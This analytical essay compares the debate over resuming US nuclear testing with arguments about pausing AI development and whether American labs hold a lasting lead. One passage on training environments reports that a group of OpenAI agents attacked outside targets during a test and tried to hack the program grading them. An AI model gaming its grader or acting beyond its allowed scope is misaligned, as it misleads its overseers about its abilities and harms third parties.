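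The Week's *Should the US resume nuclear testing?* quotes Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, on the "asymmetry in test data" between the United States and China, which she says annoys officials in Beijing. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Jeffrey Lewis argued that if the United States resumed testing, Russia, China and newer nuclear states would follow, learn from their own tests and improve their weapons. Lewis also believes that the United States understands nuclear weapons much better now than it did when it was testing them.

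However, the length of a country's test record is only a rough guide to how much it would learn from new tests. The United States has conducted about a thousand tests, but during the Cold War it rarely exploded a warhead with a pit several decades old, which its designers could do now. It could therefore learn a lot from its first few new tests, before further tests began to add less.

Russia doesn't fit the prediction well either, because it already has a long test record. Hecker still expects it to benefit, because it is developing unusual weapons such as the Poseidon, a huge nuclear-powered torpedo. India fits the prediction better than China does. One well-measured explosion could show whether its two-stage design works, which Indian scientists have disputed since 1998. Hecker thinks India, Pakistan and North Korea might find it politically easier to resume testing if any of the three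 largest powers did.

The Military Times opinion article *Why the US should resume testing its nuclear arsenal* (2026) objects that only a fraction of the old American tests are relevant to the health of today's arsenal. This is true, but some Chinese tests must also be irrelevant to today's Chinese warheads. If a tenth of each country's tests still mattered, the United States would have about 100 useful tests and China about 5. Another test would still add far more to the Chinese record. The relevant share may be higher in China because it has built fewer types of warhead, but it could hardly be high enough to close the gap.

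### What tests of different sizes can teach

The smallest very-low-yield tests, called hydronuclear tests, may release less energy than a pound of TNT. The United States secretly carried out dozens of them during the 1958–1961 testing moratorium, after computer models at Los Alamos suggested that an accident could set off a nuclear explosion in some American weapons. Eisenhower approved the experiments, and American officials did not consider them nuclear explosions. Hecker counts 35 at Los Alamos and a smaller number by Livermore in Nevada.

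The results led Los Alamos to modify its weapons. In 1966 a B-52 carrying nuclear bombs crashed near Palomares, Spain, and scattered plutonium. Hecker believes that without the modifications the crash would probably have caused a significant nuclear explosion. Very small tests can therefore be extremely valuable when designers have a specific question that they cannot answer with their codes.

American codes have improved a great deal since then. A 2026 analysis by the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, summarises what the National Academies concluded in 2012 about tests of different sizes.

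| Size of test | What it could achieve | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Hydronuclear, up to perhaps two kilograms of TNT | Some help in maintaining or modernising existing types of warhead | Russia to some extent; the United States very little; no specific finding on China |
| 1 to 100 tons | A partial check of design codes, modernisation and new low-yield weapons | The United States, Russia and China |
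| Several tests of multiple kilotons | New strategic weapons outside the range a country has already tested | Any of the three that wanted such weapons |

The Academies based their finding about Russia on that country's long experience with hydronuclear tests. This complicates the idea that new data help the least experienced states most. A test that releases almost no energy reveals little about a full explosion unless designers can connect the two with a code they have checked against larger tests. A country that has conducted more of those larger tests can make better use of a small one. The United States has conducted larger tests too, but the Academies thought its stewardship tools already provided more than hydronuclear tests could.

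The Hoover Institution says tiny nuclear tests could also benefit China somewhat. According to Hecker, China was not interested in them during the treaty negotiations because it lacked the technical sophistication to benefit, but it certainly has that now. China would gain much more from large tests.

Schneider (2025) thinks secret tests could matter a lot, and in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* quotes a technical judgement that tests of up to 500 tons would let designers study a critical early step towards a primary's full yield. JASON similarly judged in its 1995 study, *Nuclear Testing*, that tests too small to reach that step would be of limited value to the United States. It thought tests of up to 500 tons could add to long-term confidence in American warheads, but only if they continued indefinitely, and it gave them a lower priority than stewardship.

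In June 1995, at a conference in Omaha, the American laboratories explained what they could do under yield limits of ten kilotons, one kiloton or less. Hecker wanted to keep the right to conduct hydronuclear tests because the earlier ones had been so useful, but other experts doubted their value. Hecker later told Senator Kyl that a robust testing programme would increase confidence in the stockpile, but that replacing stewardship with an occasional test would reduce that confidence over the long term.

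### The accusations against Russia and China

Since 2019, the US State Department has accused Russia and China in its compliance reports, but in different terms. It judged that some Russian activities had failed to meet the zero-yield standard. It wrote that China had probably carried out several "nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, a description that could include permitted subcritical work, and that its activities raised compliance concerns. Later reports repeated these judgements. The April 2025 report identified no new problems with either country's moratorium, according to the Hoover Institution.

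*Donald Trump's Nuclear Delusions* (Markey, 2026) quotes Vice Admiral Richard Correll, Trump's nominee to lead US Strategic Command, who told Congress in October 2025 that neither China nor Russia had conducted a nuclear explosive test. His statement contradicts the State Department's finding on Russia unless he was referring only to tests larger than hydronuclear ones.

Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, made the accusation against China much more specific on 6 February 2026, when he said that China had conducted nuclear tests that produced a yield, including one on 22 June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports further details that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave on 17 February. He put the 2020 event, which a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded, at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and magnitude 2.75.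 Yeaw said that there was very little possibility it was anything but an explosion, and that the data did not fit an earthquake or mining blasts.

Public estimates of the yield differ. Yeaw put it at 10 tons, or more if China took steps to weaken the seismic signal. The Hoover Institution derives about 20 tons from the National Academies' 2012 report. The formula for Kazakhstan that critics applied to India's tests gives about 5 tons, but scientists had fitted it to much larger explosions. So even if the event were confirmed as a nuclear explosion, it would still be quite unclear how much China could have learned from it.

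The monitoring organisation in Vienna did not confirm the American claim. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, said on 6 February that its network could detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield. On 17 February Floyd (2026) said the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans gave. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and he said nobody could confidently assess their cause "with this data alone". His coordinates put them about 60 kilometres apart, so either they were separate events or the network could locate them only roughly.

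In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, CSIS researchers report that they searched several geological databases for independent evidence and found no seismic event at the Chinese test site that day. The US Geological Survey recorded a magnitude 4.1 event that evening, but the researchers thought it unlikely to be related because it was about 200 kilometres away and ten kilometres deep. Their search does not rule out a test, because the databases may omit events as small as the two that Floyd described.

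Seismic data alone may not be enough to show that an explosion was nuclear. In September 2026 the United States used chemical explosives in Nevada to imitate a concealed nuclear test. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the accusations against China. If a chemical explosion can usefully imitate a nuclear test, one could in principle have produced the signal from Kazakhstan. The Hoover Institution notes that Yeaw may have other information, in which case his claim and Floyd's caution are compatible. The American government has not published enough for outsiders to verify the claim.

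China denies the accusation. NDTV reported that a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called it political manipulation and said the United States wanted a pretext for its own tests. Putin told his security council in November 2025 that Russia had always strictly kept its obligations under the treaty.

These denials may depend on what counts as a test, which neither country has specified for its moratorium, according to the Hoover Institution. Hecker writes that the negotiating record shows both accepted zero yield, but his Russian counterparts complained that this standard made no sense and that nobody could verify it. They did not consider hydronuclear experiments forbidden. A Russian official could therefore sincerely deny testing while knowing of experiments that breach the American standard. It would be much harder to argue that an explosion of ten tons was not a nuclear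 explosion.

### The case against abstaining alone

The administration argues that the United States is putting itself at a disadvantage. The National Interest's *Are Nuclear Tests Back?* (2025) reports that Trump and CIA director John Ratcliffe claim rivals are using low-level tests to gain an advantage in modernising their arsenals. Paul Robinson warned of the same problem in 1999. The State Department has also said that if states interpret a moratorium differently, those with the looser interpretation can gradually gain a strategic advantage.

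Even if Russia learned little from any one test, the benefits could add up if it conducted a few hydronuclear tests every year for decades while the United States conducted none. Russia could also keep more of its staff experienced in testing, while nearly all the Americans who once conducted nuclear tests have retired.

But the two countries would not benefit equally. The National Academies found that hydronuclear tests could help Russia but would add little to American stewardship. If the United States matched Russia test for test at this size, it would remove the legal inequality but probably still learn less. The Hoover Institution notes that no American official has argued that the country needs to test for technical reasons, and that the administration bases its case entirely on equality and reciprocity.

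Supporters outside the government go further. Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, wrote in 2024 that the United States should test to maintain technical and numerical superiority over China and Russia combined. The Heritage Foundation's *America Must Prepare to Test Nuclear Weapons* argues that a test may be necessary to convince adversaries that the country has resolve and a credible arsenal. A test meant to convince adversaries would only have to work, and might teach designers very little.

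The Military Times article also questions the prediction that rivals would follow an American test, arguing that if Russia and China have already tested at low yields without one, they are acting for their own reasons. This is a fair point about very small tests, but even the American accusers do not claim that either country has resumed testing at several kilotons, which the monitoring network would almost certainly detect. Something seems to be restraining both countries from the larger tests, which they would learn more from, and an American test could remove that restraint.

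### From the order to December 2026

Trump's order was confusing. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Goodman and Mallin, in *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, note that Trump also wrongly claimed the United States had the largest arsenal, when Russia has more weapons if undeployed ones are counted. Three days after the announcement, Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the planned tests "are not nuclear explosions." Trump told *60 Minutes* that he had ordered tests because Russia and China were secretly testing underground.

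DiNanno's speech in February suggested that Trump wanted to match the alleged Russian and Chinese tests, but it did not settle how large American tests would be. If they were hydronuclear tests, they might release up to two kilograms of TNT equivalent. If they matched the American estimate for the Chinese explosion, they would release ten tons, about 5,000 times as much.

Russia has threatened to respond in kind if another state tests. In November 2025 Putin asked officials to propose possible first steps towards preparing for tests, though his spokesman said he had only told them to consider whether to begin preparations. Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, reported the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov's warning that Russia would take "appropriate and proportionate countermeasures" if another state tested. Ulyanov also thought it too optimistic to rule out a resumption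 of testing.

The known recent American activity in Nevada has not included a nuclear explosive test. NNSA (2026) said the chemical explosion of 30 September was meant to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests. Türkiye Gazetesi's report on the explosion, *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, noted that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosive tests.

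On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, wrote the same day that a senior State Department official had not ruled out a full-scale underground test. As of December 2026, no such test by the United States, Russia or China was publicly known.

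How soon the United States could test in Nevada depends on what it wants to learn. NNSA's plan for fiscal year 2018 estimated 6 to 10 months for a simple test with waivers and simplified procedures, 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented one, and about 60 months for a test to develop a new capability. If work had begun on the day of Trump's order, a simple test could have taken place between April and August 2026, and a fully instrumented one no earlier than October 2027.

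These estimates are old, and even the Military Times article, which favours testing, says the necessary infrastructure and expertise have deteriorated. Hecker thinks Russia and China could resume full-scale tests much sooner than the United States, given how active their test sites have been in recent years. The United States might then suffer the political damage of a quick demonstration and wait years for useful data, while its rivals conducted informative tests of their own.

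### What follows if the accusations are true or false

If the accusations are false, the halt is working much as its American supporters hoped. Rivals may improve their computers and laboratory experiments, but they are not adding data from new explosions. An American test would give Russia, China and India a reason to resume testing, and China and India would probably gain more from renewed testing than the United States would. The United States might still want to test an aged pit, but the result would have to be worth more to it than the lead it gave up.

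If the accusations against Russia and China are true only for hydronuclear tests, the halt is uneven but still prevents rivals from conducting the tests that would teach them most. Russia can perhaps maintain its existing warheads with more confidence, and China may have begun to learn how to use such tests. Neither is likely to develop new strategic weapons outside the range it has already tested. The United States has a legitimate complaint, but its own hydronuclear tests would do little to restore its position.

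If China has conducted tests with yields of around ten tons or more, the second premise of the American claim is partly wrong, because a rival is regenerating some of the missing data. According to the National Academies, tests of this size can help to check codes, modernise an arsenal and develop low-yield weapons. Such tests are much more worrying than hydronuclear tests, especially if China repeats them. But China would need larger tests to move far beyond its 1990s designs, so the United States still benefits from a halt to those.

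Full-scale American tests might be a poor response even then, as the invented figures for margin and uncertainty illustrate. Suppose both countries have a margin of 3, and secret tests reduce the rival's uncertainty from 4 to 3. Its ratio of margin to uncertainty rises from 0.75 to 1, while the American ratio stays at 2. If the United States then resumes full-scale testing and the rival follows, American uncertainty might fall from 1.5 to 1.2 and the rival's from 3 to 1.5, making the ratios 2.5 and 2. The United States would know more about its own warheads, but its lead would shrink from 1 to 0.5.

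This result assumes that full-scale tests would teach the rival more and that the lead is what matters. A government with serious doubts about its own warheads might reasonably accept a smaller lead to resolve them by testing, much as the Joint Chiefs in 1958 cared more about particular weapons than about relative position. The laboratories' annual assessments have so far reported no need to test.

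The United States would do better to find out whether the accusations are true and, if possible, stop the tests. In June 2023 the head of NNSA said the United States was open to letting other countries monitor its subcritical experiments with radiation detectors if they allowed the same. Kimball (2025), the director of the Arms Control Association, proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers hold technical talks on very-low-yield tests. Hecker would accept an agreement among the five powers either to permit hydronuclear experiments for everyone or to forbid them with adequate verification.

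Such cooperation has a precedent. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion at the Nevada test site, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at the main Soviet site. The measurements helped win support for the 1974 treaty, which the Senate approved by 98 votes to 0 in 1990. But those scientists were checking a limit of 150 kilotons. Inspectors looking for a hydronuclear test might have to detect a release of energy smaller than that of a pound of TNT, so each country would probably have to let them much closer to its secret experiments.

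## Does AI development have anything like a nuclear test record?

Like nuclear weapons programs, AI companies run expensive experiments and keep the results secret. American companies, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, are ahead of Chinese ones. In 2026, politicians, executives and researchers argued over whether slowing AI development would protect that lead or lose it. The test ban is a close precedent for such a slowdown only if AI companies have data that their rivals need and cannot produce themselves.

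### Who has compared the two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The draft would restrict training, the process that gives an AI model its abilities, based on the number of arithmetic steps it takes. Monitoring would begin at 10²² steps, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in about a week. Developers could not use more than 10²³ steps to train existing models further. The drafters would have preferred to limit what a trained model can do.

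*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers how to verify rules on training AI with large numbers of specialised chips. It concludes that, with some preparation, inspectors would face problems no worse than those arms control has already managed. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, which is a reason to start work on AI verification early.

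Two more sceptical articles stress how visible nuclear tests are. *What if Anthropic is right?*, from the trade press, says that a test explosion has an unmistakable signature, while a training run takes place in a data centre that looks like thousands of others. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, a forum post, adds that better algorithms leave no physical trace. This contrast holds for large explosions, but hydronuclear tests are also very hard to detect. A training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months is probably easier to find than a small experiment with a new algorithm.

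*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, lists several differences between the two. AI is software, it advances much faster, and private companies dominate it, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on.

These works are mainly about how governments could control AI. The comparison below between a nuclear test record and what AI companies accumulate is an inference from how each is used. The four candidates for an AI equivalent are logs of past experiments, private evaluation sets, training environments and computing power.

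### Logs of past experiments

Before a company trains the model it will release, its engineers test ideas in many smaller training runs. The logs of these runs show which ideas worked and which failed, so they are the nearest equivalent to a nuclear test record.

This work costs far more than the final training run. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, plus $1.8 billion on running models for users. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs of released models cost about $500 million. The other $4.5 billion, roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's computing budget, went to experiments, basic research, artificial training data and similar work.

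The estimate is rough, partly because OpenAI showed investors the underlying figures in September 2024, before the year was over. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumes that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, which gives a cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of the R&D total, so it seems safe to conclude that most of the money went elsewhere.

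A rival that learns which ideas worked can skip many of the experiments, much as Chinese designers in 1966 benefited from knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible. If followers do this, final training runs should take up a larger share of their R&D computing than of the leader's. Denain and Wu checked two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. MiniMax's share would be about 12 per cent without the training runs for its video models, though that figure is probably too low. Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive.

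The logs also lose value as developers find ways to get the same result with less computing. Estimates of the yearly gain range widely. An experiment that cost $9 million two years ago would now cost $2.25 million if efficiency doubled each year, or $90,000 if it rose tenfold each year. Methods also change, and logs from an older method may be of little help with a new one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes how OpenAI used less computing for the final training of a newer model, while its total R&D spending on computing was growing to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

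The most important difference from nuclear weapons is that AI companies can run new experiments. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, around seven times its 2024 total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. An AI company can check its prediction of how a new model will perform by training the model, while a weapons laboratory that has stopped testing can't detonate an altered warhead to check its own. Old logs save the AI company time and money, but it can replace them by running new experiments.

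### Private evaluations and training environments

An evaluation set is a collection of problems used to measure what a model can do. Developers keep some sets private so that no model can learn the answers during training. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* describes one called FrontierMath, which OpenAI sponsored. It has over a hundred difficult mathematics problems that more than 70 mathematicians helped write. Leading mathematicians expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest ones for several years.

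Models can improve quickly on a difficult set of problems. OpenAI soon claimed that its o3 model solved 25 per cent of FrontierMath, although that figure covers the whole set, not just the hardest problems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that scores on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months.

Once the best models solve nearly every problem in a benchmark, it can no longer show which of them is better. Nuclear test data do not lose their usefulness this way, and the data behind Livermore's energy balance problem became more useful with time.

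Copying also does more damage to evaluation problems than to nuclear test data. The owner of stolen test data can still use them, but once evaluation problems leak, developers can train on them, and a high score then means little to anyone. A set that stays secret can reveal a lead that public tests hide. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared secret and public tests, found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But knowing the size of a lead does not increase it, and rivals can write their own problems.

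Training environments contribute more directly to better models. They are simulated tasks, such as repairing a computer program, that a model attempts repeatedly while software scores the results. Training then makes successful behaviour more likely. A company with thousands of good environments may well have an advantage, but there is little public evidence of how large it is or how long it lasts. Rivals can build their own environments, and a thief could copy them completely because they are software. Environments also lose value once models have mastered the tasks.

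An environment's value depends on how accurately it scores models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) how a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside targets during a test that summer and tried to hack the program grading them. If a model can get a high score by cheating, its developers learn the wrong lesson from the score, as India's designers would from a wrong official yield. However, AI developers can fix the grader and repeat the test.

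### Computing power

Computing power is used to produce data, so it is more like a test site than a test record. It is also the hardest of the four for a rival to obtain. In a paper on AI competition, Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient of leading models and credits American export controls with part of the lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports the paper's forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it benefits from the controls it recommends.

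The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and that this advantage is worth one to two years of progress. China's LineShine is a single machine, so it does not contradict the estimate, which covers all the chips in each country. Chan testified to a US House committee that Chinese companies make up for scarce chips with more efficient models. They can also rent computing power abroad or use smuggled chips.

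| | Can rivals regenerate it? | Does it go out of date? | Can rivals copy it? | Does a rule stop new data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test record | Not without nuclear tests | Slowly | Yes, but it fits the owner's designs best | Yes, national moratoria |
| Logs of past experiments | Yes, at a falling cost | Quickly | Yes, and rivals can infer some results | No |
| Private evaluation sets | Yes, by writing new problems | Once models solve nearly all the problems | Yes, but leaks spoil them | No |
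| Training environments | Yes, with enough work | Once models master them | Yes | No |
| Computing power | Only by getting more chips | As better chips appear | No, but they can rent or smuggle chips | Export controls slow China down |

None of the three kinds of data matches the test record on the first and last points, which matter most for a lasting lead. Computing power comes closer on the first point, but the United States' advantage would shrink if it stopped buying chips while China continued.

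### Learning from a rival's model

Unlike weapons laboratories, AI companies also face the problem of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anyone who can use a commercial AI model can collect its answers, while a country cannot learn much about a warhead in another country's missile.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and pointed out that many AI companies use the technique. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because GLM-5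 could have learned to do so from AI-generated text on the web.

Distillation can pass on abilities that took many experiments to develop without passing on the experiments. Espionage may have helped China's warhead designers in a similar way. A company that has only copied a model's answers may not know why the model works or how to improve on it.

Estimates of how far followers lag are all under a year. Many of them compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but the gap between open and closed models is not exactly the gap between China and the United States.

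More direct comparisons disagree about whether Chinese models are catching up. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. An American agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put one of these models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind and concluded that the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the American agency probably has its own political agenda, and that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap.

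The lag also depends on the skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyberattack and defence. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) thought export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Advances also spread beyond large companies. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less. A company therefore needs to keep improving its models to stay ahead, whereas the United States has kept its lead in nuclear test data for more than 30 years without adding to it.

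### A halt and a cap have different effects

An AI pause could be a halt or a cap. A halt to all experiments and training, like the zero-yield nuclear test ban, would leave the leader ahead. A cap would forbid models above a certain level of capability, much as the 1974 treaty limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, so followers could keep working until they reached that level.

Suppose the leader is already at the cap when it takes effect, the follower is four months behind, and both obey the cap for twelve months. The time the follower needs is

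months to reach the cap = lag in months / speed

where a speed of 1 means the follower's pace before the cap.

| Follower's speed | Reaches the cap | Time the two are level before the cap ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After 4 months | 8 months |
| 1/2 | After 8 months | 4 months |
| 1/3 | After 12 months | None |

The follower would still be four months behind at the end of a perfect twelve-month halt, but it catches up under the cap in every row of the table.

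The follower's speed is the most doubtful assumption, because a follower that learns from the leader's new models will slow down when they stop appearing. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tries to account for this. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if only the United States halted. This implies that China would progress at a third of its former speed if the lag is four months, or two-thirds if it is eight. If the lag is eight months but China slows to half speed, it would need 16 months to catch up and would still be behind when the cap ended.

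A real halt would probably not stop all progress. The simplest pause the group proposes would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The group admits that companies might produce training data in advance and that their staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently.

AI capability can rise under a fixed limit on training computation as developers become more efficient. If efficiency triples in a year, the limit has to fall to a third of its original level to keep capability constant, and if efficiency rises tenfold, it has to fall to a tenth. The 2025 draft treaty provides for adjusting its limits, but officials would have to know how fast efficiency was improving, and estimates vary.

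Progress after a cap ends depends partly on computing power. The AI Futures Project warns that chips could pile up during an international agreement that bars their use for improving models, and allow very rapid progress once the agreement collapsed. If the United States still had ten times as many chips as China, it could soon regain its lead. A cap can therefore bring the two countries' models level without removing the advantage in chips that produced the gap.

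*AI breakout time*, another forum post, addresses this danger with an idea from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. It proposes setting the cap far enough below a dangerous level that other countries would notice a violator before it reached that level. Under such a cap, a lead in existing models would matter less than the ability to advance quickly beyond the cap.

### Would slowing down protect the American lead?

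The best-known proposals of 2026 called for less than a pause. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing the frontier", or deliberately controlling how fast AI advances. Amodei took up the phrase in September and called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, then agreed limits among democratic countries, and finally coordination with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

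If the United States slows AI development to half speed and China does not slow down, a four-month American lead disappears in eight months. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he therefore supports restrictions on chip exports to China and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

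The newsletter article *America First* suggests that the United States might lose nothing by slowing down alone, because Chinese companies would slow down too if they depend on American models for their progress. The article describes this as speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American ones. Chinese companies have invented techniques that American companies now use, so they would probably still make some progress.

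American opponents think the risk is too great. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China, and President Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects for a different reason. He supports regulation but does not want the industry to police itself, and he notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

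Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would be enough for the United States to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead it needed, nobody had a clear answer. By contrast, the Eisenhower advisers who favoured a test halt in 1958 wanted it to begin at a definite point, after the Hardtack tests. Without such a point, a government can always postpone a slowdown until it is further ahead. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about the competition with China as settled and ignoring contrary evidence.

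Official Chinese reactions resembled the complaint a Chinese weapons scientist made in 2002 about the test ban. KPBS reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering", while the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Another Global Times article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), cites Chinese experts who believe that both American camps want to contain China and differ only in method. They are right that Amodei wants to keep China behind, since he says so openly. This does not show that his concern about safety is a pretext, and the Global Times also has a political purpose.

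*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, raises the question of whether China would pause AI development while American companies were ahead. The forum user alesziegler thinks China might accept a ceiling that applied equally to both countries, but would be unlikely to agree to stay below the United States. China's behaviour in 1996 fits this view fairly well, since it signed the test ban only after testing the warheads it needed.

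By the same reasoning, China would be more likely to accept a cap on AI than a halt, at least until its own models were good enough for its purposes. But a cap would let China catch up, so it would be less likely than a halt to preserve an American lead.
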